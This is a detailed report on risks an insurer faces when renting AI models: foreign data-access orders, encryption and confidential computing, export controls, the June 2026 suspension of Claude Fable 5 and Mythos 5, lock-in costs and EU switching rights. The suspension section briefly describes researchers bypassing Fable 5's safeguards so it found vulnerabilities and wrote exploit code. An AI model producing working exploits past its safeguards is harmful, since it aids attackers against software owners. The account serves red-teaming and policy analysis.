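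The EU's e-evidence rules began to apply on 18 August 2026. They let an authority in one member state send a production order directly to a provider in another, wherever the data is stored. Providers that offer services in the EU must have an establishment or legal representative there to receive these orders, even if their headquarters are elsewhere.

OVHcloud is a French company that often presents itself as an alternative to American hosts. In April 2024 an Ontario court ordered it to give Canada's federal police account data linked to four IP addresses on servers in France, the UK and Australia. OVHcloud objected that its Canadian subsidiary had no access to the data and that disclosure would breach French law. A judge ruled against it on 25 September 2025, and it has applied for judicial review.

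The law firm CMS says the order bound the Canadian subsidiary, while another firm, Bär & Karrer, says it bound the French parent, because the court considered the parent "virtually" present in Canada through its subsidiary. On either reading, keeping the group's systems separate did not stop the order. However, this is one contested ruling, and the police wanted account records, not the customers' files.

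The insurer cannot avoid every government by choosing a European host, but the choice still matters. The insurer is already subject to German or French orders and can contest them in courts it knows. It has much less influence over a foreign order that its supplier receives in secret.

### Why customer-held keys do not cover inference

If the insurer holds the encryption keys, a warrant for its stored files gives investigators very little. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data, and CMS thinks a provider without the key probably could not be forced to share the data.

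If the insurer encrypted its 40 terabytes of documents and kept the key in a device in its own building, a cloud host served with an FBI warrant could produce only scrambled files. Investigators would have to approach the insurer or ask the European authorities for help. Hosts also sell a weaker arrangement called "bring your own key", in which the customer usually creates the key but uploads it to the host's key service, so the host's systems can still use it.

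Customer-held keys no longer protect a claim once a claims handler asks the model to summarize it. The insurer's system decrypts the claim and sends it over an encrypted connection. The provider's server then has to remove the connection's encryption, because the model computes on the unencrypted text. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for large language models. The claim is therefore readable in the provider's memory while the model is working, and it stays readable afterward if the provider logs it.

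Searching documents creates the same problem. A tool that answers questions from the insurer's archive needs an index of the text, and an index on the provider's servers can reveal much of what the encrypted files contain. The insurer could run the index itself and send the model only the passages needed for each answer.

Zero data retention helps because a warrant for stored data cannot produce text the provider never stored. To capture future prompts, criminal investigators would generally need a wiretap order, which US law makes harder to get than an ordinary warrant. A Section 702 directive, however, can cover both stored and future communications.

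### How confidential computing narrows the gap

With confidential computing, only the processor decrypts the customer's data. Before sending anything, the customer's system checks the machine through a process called remote attestation. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in its protected area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's system verifies the signature, checks that the fingerprint matches a software version it has approved, and only then sends the data or releases the decryption key.

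If a government ordered the cloud host to install software that copied prompts, the fingerprint would change and the insurer's system would refuse to connect. The host could not secretly read the claims, though it could still switch the service off.

The insurer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is likely to be Intel, AMD or Nvidia, all American companies. It also has to trust whoever wrote the protected software, because a fingerprint identifies a program without revealing what it does. Approved software could log every prompt. An independent auditor can reduce this risk by reading the code, but the model developer may not allow it. If the insurer accepts updates automatically, or lets the host verify the fingerprints, the check loses most of its value.

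The host's physical possession of the machines is another weakness. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail recovered secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000 and was attached to the memory. The attack requires physical access, which a cloud host has, and the manufacturers generally do not promise protection against such attacks.

The table shows what the insurer's provider could hand over in readable form under each arrangement.

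| Data | Ordinary settings | Zero data retention | Customer-held keys | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored claims files | All | All | None | All, unless the customer also holds the keys |
| Logs of prompts and answers | All | None, except flagged content and excluded features | All, unless the same keys protect the logs | Only what the approved software writes out |
| Text during inference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, barring a flaw or a physical attack |
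| Account and usage records | All | All | All | All |

An insurer with very sensitive files would need to combine all three protections, and its provider would still have the account records.

### What contracts promise and what EU law adds

Providers commonly promise to tell the customer about a disclosure order if the law allows it, try to redirect the authorities to the customer, challenge unlawful demands, and disclose no more than they must. The EU's standard contractual clauses for sending personal data abroad, which many providers include in their data processing addenda, impose similar duties.

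The promise to redirect is probably the most valuable, because it lets the insurer respond through its own lawyers and courts. It is also the easiest for investigators to defeat, since they can refuse to deal with the insurer and obtain a gag order. No contract can excuse a provider from obeying a valid warrant, and most promises of notice expressly apply only where the law allows notice. The insurer can still ask for notice within two business days of the end of any gag order, and a commitment to contest any gag order that has no end date.

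The GDPR limits what a provider may do with personal data such as medical reports. Under Article 28, a processor must follow the customer's instructions unless EU or member state law requires otherwise, so a US warrant does not release it from those instructions. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although the provider may be able to transfer the data on another ground in the GDPR. An unlawful transfer can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

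These rules do not bind a US judge, but they can affect the decision. Under the older comity rules, a provider has a stronger case if it has acted in good faith and faces severe penalties abroad. If European regulators never enforced Article 48, the provider would have a weaker argument in a US court.

Article 32 of the Data Act similarly protects non-personal data held in the EU, such as the insurer's pricing formulas. Since 12 September 2025, cloud providers have had to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data when this would conflict with EU or national law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign country's law requires the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific. A court in that country must also be able to review the provider's objection and take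 account of the interests that EU law protects.

A US warrant probably meets the requirement to be specific. It is debatable whether it meets the last condition, because the CLOUD Act's conflict procedure is not available to providers defending EU customers, and the older comity rules give judges wide discretion. A provider that is unsure can ask the relevant national authority for an opinion and may refuse the order if it receives no reply within a month, but a US court may want the data sooner.

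Article 32 also requires the provider to tell the customer about a foreign request before complying, but the provider may stay silent for as long as secrecy is necessary for a law enforcement investigation. In practice, this exception covers most CLOUD Act warrants. Article 28 is more useful to a buyer because it requires providers to publish which country's jurisdiction covers the infrastructure for each service and a general description of their measures against foreign government access. Their contracts must list the web pages with this information. The insurer can read those pages before it signs and ask the provider to attach them to the order form.

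## Government orders to stop the service

Unlike a disclosure order, a cut-off order stops the insurer's claims tool, and the insurer may not learn of the order until its requests begin to fail. Governments cut off AI services under sanctions and export controls, which put different customers at risk.

### Sanctions and export controls

Sanctions target people, companies and countries. A government publishes a list, and companies under its authority must stop dealing with anyone on it. The US Treasury keeps the main American list, and its Russia sanctions cover some cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. EU sanctions bind EU citizens and companies, and anyone else for the business they do in the EU. Both US and EU sanctions generally also cover companies that listed persons own. An ordinary insurer is unlikely to be listed, but sanctions could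 apply to it if a listed person became its majority shareholder.

The US Export Administration Regulations, enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Because export controls apply to products, they can cut off all of a model's foreign customers at once, whatever those customers have done. An insurer that has done nothing wrong is therefore more at risk from export controls than from sanctions.

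The bureau can impose a licence requirement immediately, without publishing a rule, by sending a company an "is informed" letter, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). It does not publish them, so customers cannot look them up.

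### Why a provider that obeys is normally not in breach

Most providers address government orders in their contracts. Anthropic excludes liability for suspending service, including when the law prohibits providing it, and may terminate immediately on notice if it reasonably believes that applicable law prohibits it from serving a customer. Since a reasonable belief is enough, the customer would probably recover nothing even if a court later held the order unlawful.

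A European customer, whose contract is with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary under Irish law, might argue that a US order is not "applicable law". The argument is weak because the same terms forbid customers to give anyone access where US export law prohibits it, so both sides have accepted that US law matters.

Without such a clause, the customer's position would be stronger. Under the EU's Rome I regulation, a court may give effect to a foreign prohibition that makes performing the contract unlawful in the country where it is performed. If the provider runs the model in Sweden, an American prohibition might not qualify.

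The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, prohibits European companies from complying with certain US sanctions, which in 2025 concerned Cuba and Iran. Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with Bank Melli Iran in 2018, after the US restored its Iran sanctions, and the bank sued in Hamburg. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that if the evidence suggested Telekom was complying with the US sanctions, Telekom had to prove that it ended the contracts for another reason. The court added that annulling a termination must not impose disproportionate losses on the company. The statute would not have helped anyone in June 2026, because the US laws it listed did not include export controls on AI.

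### The June 2026 order against two Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity through a programme called Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

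After the US government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June (11:21 pm in Frankfurt). The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could still apply for a licence.

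The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, attributes the global shutdown to the difficulty of enforcing a nationality rule on a shared service. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

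David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused because it put sales of its product ahead of safety, and the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

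Anthropic answered that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. It argued that regulators would halt nearly all new releases if they applied this standard across the industry. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process with clear rules.

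The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) relays a source's claim that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. But *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Officials may have made these requests without mentioning national security, but customers had no warning in either case.

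The best public evidence on the technical dispute comes from Anthropic's later tests, in which eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. This seriously weakens the case for an emergency order, since foreign attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. The government may have had other evidence, but the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses without explaining which of those uses the models enabled.

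Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. However, DW reported that OpenAI had been asked, though not ordered, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests a wider concern about these models.

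### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The June order was the first known use of export controls against a particular AI model. Applying these controls is legally difficult because a customer who sends a prompt receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers.

The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether this is an export. Inside the US, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

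The government has some reasonable arguments. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, notes that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. Commerce could also argue that access lets foreigners extract the technology itself through distillation. Loveless replies that the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule even though people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them.

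Another theory is that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. The theory would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking all foreign users, so the case for a total ban would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export law to foreign remote access. The House would have had less reason to pass the bill if the law already covered such access.

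The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may make the case moot. No court ruled against the department while the order was in force, so buyers should assume that it could use the same power again.

### Whether a cloud host or a European region kept the models available

Customers who used Fable 5 through a cloud host lost access too. AWS had launched the model on Bedrock in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. On 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to an AWS status notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Even a Swedish company sending prompts to servers in Sweden lost the model.

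The order applied to the model wherever it was hosted, so using a European data centre made no difference. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists what needed a licence, including sending the model from one foreign country to another and transferring it within a single foreign country. A copy already in Stockholm was therefore still under US control. AWS, an American company, would have risked criminal and civil penalties by ignoring the order.

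Google Cloud and Microsoft customers were in the same position. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to re-enable Fable on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible, and Google Cloud told developers that Fable would return soon. Microsoft had made its Claude service generally available on 29 June, while the controls were still in force. Customers could choose a global or a US data zone, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026), so Europeans had no regional version even of the models that remained available.

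Customers who used Fable through resellers also lost access. GitHub suspended it in all versions of its Copilot coding assistant that day (GitHub, 2026). On GitLab, a rival development platform, everyone who had selected Fable in the AI chat got an error and had to choose another model by hand, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026).

Service also returned unevenly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model listed in five regions on 1 July, including Ireland and Tokyo but not Stockholm. The tester's requests succeeded through the US route but failed through the global route. A customer whose contract or regulator required processing in Sweden may have had to wait longer.

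### What customers could claim

The order prohibited Anthropic from serving the insurer's European staff, so the June suspension fits Anthropic's clause exactly and the insurer could claim nothing.

An American company with only American employees would have a better argument, since the order did not prohibit Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic could reply that it reasonably believed it could not serve anyone lawfully without checking nationality. It could also rely on its right to suspend service when continuing would materially increase its costs, which is probably enough because checking every user would have been expensive. Even if the customer won, the liability cap and the exclusion of lost profits would leave it little to recover.

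Most customers lost little because the models had been on sale for only three days. The insurer would have lost even less if it had kept its medical reports on an older Claude model, which the order did not affect.

If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, the insurer would have lost €60,000 a day, or €1.14 million over 19 days, roughly as long as Fable was unavailable. Those 19 days would also have accounted for about €62,000 of the annual minimum commitment.

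### How the controls ended

In a letter on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter listed them in an annex and also covered their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June, Lutnick ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platform the next day.

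Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations, although the second letter had also lifted the legal requirement for it. Anthropic had always limited the model to vetted partners, and said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to others, including international ones. In practice, foreign partners therefore still depended on the US government after that requirement ended.

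Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company did and promised:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.
- It will give government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and safeguards before release.
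- It will report significant jailbreaks to the government quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easily people can find it and use it.

The severity scale could help customers most, because officials might use it to distinguish a minor bypass from an emergency. But Anthropic's published commitments do not promise customers notice of a future order, and Commerce can send another letter. Early government testing may make unexpected orders less common, but it also gives American officials a larger role in deciding when a model is ready. European customers have no say in that decision.

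### The ICC prosecutor and Nayara Energy

Two cases from 2025 involved sanctions and office software rather than export controls and AI models. In February 2025 the US sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss service.

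European politicians widely took this as proof that Washington could switch off a European institution. Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet?* describes the lockout as a shock that led Dutch lawmakers to call for 30% Dutch or European cloud services by 2029. Microsoft disputed the story, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the court's sanctioned official.

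Microsoft's statement does not specify who disconnected Khan. The company may have done it, or the court may have removed his account to protect everyone else's. If the court did it, the case would be a poor example of a provider's "kill switch", but it would still show that sanctions can make a customer feel forced to cut off its own official to keep its supplier.

The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source suite from ZenDiS, a company owned by the German government. This removes an American supplier from the court's daily work, but openDesk is not a substitute for a large AI model, and it cannot protect the court's staff from other effects of sanctions. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom the US sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that American companies had closed personal accounts, including one at Amazon.

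On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns about 49%. A few days later Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from licences it had paid for, and that neither Indian nor US law required this. Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court ruled on the dispute.

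The companies disagreed about whether the EU's sanctions applied. The answer depended on which Microsoft company provided the service and from where, because the sanctions cover EU companies and business done in the EU, but not every sale an American group makes in India. Microsoft's quick reversal suggests that it had some choice. Providers have good reason to suspend service before checking whether sanctions require it, because breaking sanctions can bring heavy penalties, while a wrongful suspension usually costs them little under their own contract terms.

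The Nayara case is also a warning to buyers outside the EU about using European providers. A company in India that rents a model from Mistral is exposed to EU sanctions policy, just as the insurer is exposed to US sanctions policy.

### What a promise to go to court is worth

Microsoft announced its European digital commitments on 30 April 2025, shortly before the news about Khan's email. Brad Smith promised that if any government ordered Microsoft to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, the company would promptly contest the order by every legal means, including a lawsuit. Microsoft said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and that the promise would bind the parent company as well as its subsidiaries.

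The insurer is neither a government nor the Commission, so the announcement gives it no contractual right. It could ask for the same commitment in its order form. A ministry should check that the contract it signed includes the commitment, even if it bought the service through a reseller.

The promise is also narrow. It concerns orders to stop cloud operations in Europe, which are the most drastic kind and probably the least likely. It might not cover an order against a single customer or a single model. The June 2026 order was addressed to Anthropic, so Microsoft had no order of its own to fight. The insurer would need a promise from the model developer as well as the host.

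A provider that sues over an order normally has to obey it in the meantime, unless a judge suspends it. American courts have sometimes done this quickly. In September 2020, federal judges blocked US government bans on downloads of the Chinese apps WeChat and TikTok just before they took effect. Those bans had a published start date, which left time to sue, whereas the Fable order took effect within hours.

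Export controls are also harder to challenge than most US government decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedure for judicial review. A provider therefore has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and cannot just argue that the decision was unreasonable. The doubts about whether access is an export would help a provider argue that the department exceeded its powers.

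If Microsoft lost its case, it would have to obey the order. Smith planned for European partners to then keep services running, and for backup copies of Microsoft's code to be stored in Switzerland, where the partners would have the legal right to use them. This plan is more valuable than the promise to sue because it covers the outcome that matters most to customers.

The June order exposed a weakness in the plan. US export rules can apply to American technology abroad, even when it moves between two foreign countries. If Washington put the code itself under export controls, a European partner that used the Swiss copy could risk US penalties even with Microsoft's permission. The partner might accept that risk if its own government ordered it to continue, but the customer cannot know in advance whether it would. The customer can ask whether the partner has already run the service without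 Microsoft's help, and for how long.

AWS and Google emphasise engineering more than litigation. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in Germany in January 2026 and is separate from the company's other regions. AWS designed it to keep operating if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and staff who live in the EU have access to a copy of the source code. Google sells a version of its cloud that runs on a customer's premises with no connection to Google, and has offered its Gemini models this way. In France, Google works through S3NS, a company controlled by the defence group Thales.

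These designs protect well against a severed connection, but less well against a legal order to the American parent that owns the software. They also do not guarantee access to other companies' models, so a customer running Claude in a separate European cloud could still have lost Fable in June. Google's disconnected version is the most robust of these offers for AI, because the model is already on the customer's machines and Google cannot reach it remotely. The customer would still lose updates, and might have to stop using the model if its licence ended.

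### Preparing for a cut-off

The main protection against an order to stop the service is a substitute model that the order does not cover. The table shows which substitutes would remain available as orders become broader.

| Substitute | Order against one Claude model | Order against all of Anthropic's models | Order against all American AI suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Claude model | Works | Fails | Fails |
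| A model from another American developer | Works | Works | Fails |
| A European developer's model on a European host | Works | Works | Probably works, until it needs American updates or chips |
| An open-weight model on the customer's own machines | Works | Works | Works, with the same limits on updates and chips |

In June, customers needed only the option in the first row. The order described in the last column is much less likely, since it would badly damage America's own AI companies. Rozenshtein thinks even a prolonged ban on one leading model could have shaken confidence in the US industry. A mid-sized insurer could reasonably use another American model for everyday work and keep a smaller open-weight model for the tasks it cannot interrupt. A defence ministry might base its whole plan on the options in the last two rows.

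The substitute also needs testing before an emergency. The insurer could keep 500 past claims whose correct outcomes it knows, run both models on them every quarter, and record the differences. It could also send 5% of its daily work to the second model, which would keep the contract, the connection and the staff's experience current. If the second model costs the same as the first, this would cost about €60,000 a year, as much as one day without any service.

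Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) recommends finding every direct and indirect connection to the affected models, including sales platforms and coding tools that call them in the background. This matters because software can fail when a model it depends on disappears, as GitLab's errors show. The law firm also warns that a quickly chosen replacement may not meet the company's promises to its customers or the company's own rules on data and validation. The insurer should resolve these issues while both models are available, and record when it switched and which model handled each claim.

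Stored documents need a copy somewhere else. Downloading the insurer's 40 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take almost four days at full speed. In 90 minutes, the time Anthropic reportedly had, the insurer could retrieve about 675 gigabytes, less than 2% of the archive. The June order did not affect stored files, but Nayara's complaint shows that sanctions can. The insurer should therefore copy new documents every night to storage that a different company controls, and hold the encryption keys itself. It should also keep its prompts and test cases there, in a form that does not depend on one provider's tools.

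EU law gives the insurer some leverage over the contract. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most EU financial companies since January 2025, requires them to have documented and tested exit plans for technology that supports critical or important functions. Their contracts for such services must also include an adequate transition period, during which the provider keeps serving the customer while it moves elsewhere. If claims handling depends on the model, the insurer can point out that the law requires this clause. The Data Act also gives other business customers a right to help with switching, which mainly affects the cost of leaving.

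A transition period is most useful when the provider chooses to end the service. It cannot oblige a provider to break a government order that takes effect at once. For that case, the insurer should ask for terms that a provider can keep without breaking the law:

- **Narrow compliance.** The provider stops only the models and users that the order covers, and restores the others as soon as it can tell them apart.
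- **Same-day notice.** The provider tells the customer which service has stopped, and the legal basis if it may disclose it.
- **Licence applications.** Within five business days, the provider applies for a licence to keep serving the customer, or for time to wind the service down. Under US export rules the exporter normally applies, so the customer depends on the provider to do it.
- **Movable commitment.** The customer can spend its minimum commitment on the provider's other models. If the outage lasts more than 30 days, it can leave without paying the rest.

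Providers should find the first two easy to accept, since Anthropic published its statement on the evening of the order and left its other models running. Under the last one, they would share a loss they did not cause. The insurer can reply that it did not cause the loss either, and that the provider is better placed to deal with its own government.

The insurer also needs to decide in advance who can order the switch. The June letter arrived late on a Friday night in Europe, when the managers who approve suppliers were probably not at work. A claims system that runs through the weekend needs an engineer on call with written authority to move the work to the second model, and that engineer should have done it at least once before.

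## What it costs to leave

The insurer can use a second model during an outage without ending the contract with its main provider. To leave for good, it has to end that contract, move its documents, and rebuild whatever it had fitted to the old model. Some of these costs come from the contract, while others come from the customer's own engineering work and grow every month, even if the provider does nothing to keep its customers.

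### How customers get locked in

Minimum commitments are usually the biggest obstacle to leaving. The insurer owes €1.2 million a year even if it leaves, so switching to a cheaper competitor saves it nothing until the three-year term ends. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement made these commitments non-cancellable except where the law or the agreement allowed cancellation, and the version in force since January 2026 does the same, according to ConductAtlas.

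Volume discounts discourage customers from moving even part of their work. Suppose the insurer gets 20% off the published price in return for its commitment. At renewal it wants to move half the work, which costs €600,000 a year, to a competitor. OpenAI may remove a discount when a customer reduces its commitment, so the remaining half could cost €750,000. The insurer would then save money only if the competitor charged less than €450,000 a year for the other half, a quarter below the current price.

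The insurer can also add licences more easily than it can cut them. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, an authorised employee can add licences during the term, and the insurer pays for them until the term ends. To cut its order or decline a renewal, the insurer must give notice at least 30 days before the next term starts. If the order form renews automatically, missing that date could commit it to another term. Changes to published prices take effect 14 days after OpenAI posts them, so the same commitment can buy less than it did at signing. The order form should therefore fix the prices as well as the total.

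Cloud hosts have traditionally charged customers for taking data out but not for bringing it in. Google, AWS and Microsoft began waiving these fees for departing customers in early 2024, so the fees now mainly affect customers who use two clouds at once.

Proprietary interfaces create a less visible cost. Basic requests are fairly easy to move, because many competitors accept the format that OpenAI made popular. Agents, systems in which a model calls tools and works through several steps, are harder to move if the provider stores the conversations, runs the code and searches the files. In August 2025, OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut down its Assistants interface, which did all three. Customers who used it had to rewrite their software even if they stayed with OpenAI. Open standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, reduce this work but don't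 move the stored conversations.

A search index has a similar problem. It represents each passage as a list of numbers calculated by a particular model, and those numbers cannot be compared with another model's. The insurer could download its index and still be unable to use it with a new provider.

Engineers adjust a prompt until one model gives good answers, and the same wording may work badly with another. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, and one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. How well a format worked with one model was only weakly related to how well it worked with another. Newer models are probably less sensitive to formatting, but an insurer that rejects claims based on a model's summaries still has to retest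 its prompts when it switches models.

The insurer can take its training examples when it leaves, but not the weights of its fine-tuned model, which are useless without a base model that the provider won't release. According to ConductAtlas, when a contract ends, OpenAI also requires customers to delete any of its software from their own machines.

### When the provider retires the model

A provider can also force a customer to do much of this work by retiring a model. The table gives notice periods from the companies' 2025 terms, documentation and announcements. Each company publishes retirement dates for individual models, which a buyer should check before signing.

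| Seller | Notice before retirement | How long models last |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | Claude Opus 3 lasted about 22 months |
| OpenAI | No minimum in the May 2025 agreement; three months for a preview of GPT-4.5, a year for one version of GPT-4 | The GPT-4.5 preview lasted less than five months |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models on Azure | At least 60 days for generally available models | At least 12 months after launch |
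| Google, Gemini on Vertex AI | Google publishes a date when it releases a stable version | Usually about 12 months |
| AWS, Bedrock | At least six months | At least 12 months after launch |

These minimums are all far shorter than three years, so the insurer should expect to replace its model at least once during the contract. Buying through a cloud host can help, since AWS promises three times as much notice as Anthropic. But AWS also depends on the developer being willing to keep supplying the model.

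Chat products offer less protection against model removal than developer interfaces (APIs) do. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT's menu the same day, then brought one back for paying users after complaints. Developers could still use the older models through the API. An important business process should run through the API, with the exact model version named in each request.

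Providers have good reasons to retire models, since each one takes up expensive hardware and older models often have weaker safeguards. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this does not give customers a right to keep using the models. The insurer would benefit more from a promise of six months' notice and a period in which it can run the old and new models side by side.

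### The insurer's bill after 14 months

Suppose the insurer signed on 1 March 2026 and leaves on 1 May 2027. It has paid €1.4 million of its €3.6 million. Under a clause like section 11.3 of OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the remaining €2.2 million becomes due immediately, so the insurer should check whether its own version contains that rule.

The engineering figures below are assumptions for a mid-sized customer. The search index estimate assumes that 1% of the 40 terabytes is plain text, or about 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

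| Item | How the estimate works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid commitment | 22 months at €100,000 | €2,200,000 |
| Moving the documents | 40,000 gigabytes at €0.08 | €3,200 |
| Rewriting and testing prompts | 40 prompts, three days each, at €800 a day | €96,000 |
| Claims staff checking the answers | 500 past claims, four rounds, half an hour each, at €60 an hour | €60,000 |
| Rebuilding the fine-tuned model | 50 days at €800, plus €10,000 for computing | €50,000 |
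| Rebuilding agent tools and connections | 60 days at €800 | €48,000 |
| New search index | 100 billion tokens at €0.10 per million | €10,000 |
| Running the new service beside the old one | One month at €100,000 | €100,000 |
| **Total** | | **€2,567,200** |

The unpaid commitment makes up 86% of the bill, and the data-transfer fee about 0.1%. The remaining €364,000 is mostly the insurer's own labour.

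The insurer would have to pay the €2.2 million even if it stayed, but it would get 22 months of service in return. If it left, it would lose that service, have to buy a replacement, and owe all 22 months of fees at once. OpenAI's May 2025 terms allow a finance charge of 1.5% a month on overdue amounts that the customer has not disputed, which on this sum is €33,000 a month. An insurer that thinks the demand is excessive should dispute the invoice in writing within 30 days.

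The insurer would have to pay part of the engineering cost even if it stayed and the provider retired the model. Rewriting the prompts, checking the answers and rebuilding the fine-tuned model would cost €206,000, and leaving would add only €158,000. A retirement is therefore a good time to compare other providers, if there is enough notice. Three engineers would need eight weeks for the prompts alone, which is nearly all of a 60-day notice period.

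The insurer can reduce these costs before it wants to leave. It can keep its own copies of prompts, test claims and training examples, write its own software layer between the claims tool and the provider's interface, and run the search index itself. These steps don't reduce the commitment, which it has to negotiate before signing.

### The right to switch under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers the right to switch to another provider or to their own machines. The Act covers "data processing services", which it defines as on-demand network access to a shared pool of scalable computing resources. A rented AI model seems to fit, since the customer uses the provider's shared servers whenever it sends a prompt. But Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the definition as contested. If regulators look at the service the customer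 receives instead of the infrastructure behind it, some software sellers and resellers could fall outside the rules.

The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the contract to set out the steps:

- **Notice.** The provider can require no more than two months' notice.
- **Transition.** The switch must then take no more than 30 days, during which the provider has to keep the service running and give reasonable help. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days of the request and can take up to seven months. The customer can extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.
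- **Retrieval.** The customer has at least another 30 days to collect its data, after which the provider must erase it.

To leave on 1 May 2027, the insurer would give notice on 1 February. The transition would begin on 1 April, and the insurer could still collect its documents until the end of May. If the provider proved that it needed seven months, the transition would last until 1 November.

Providers may charge only their direct costs for switching until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. The ban covers data-transfer fees and the help that the Act requires, so the insurer would no longer pay the €3,200 in its bill. It does not cover ordinary service fees, extra help that the customer orders, or the cost of the customer's own staff. Providers may still charge their costs for regular transfers between two clouds, so the insurer might still pay for copying new documents to a second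 company every night.

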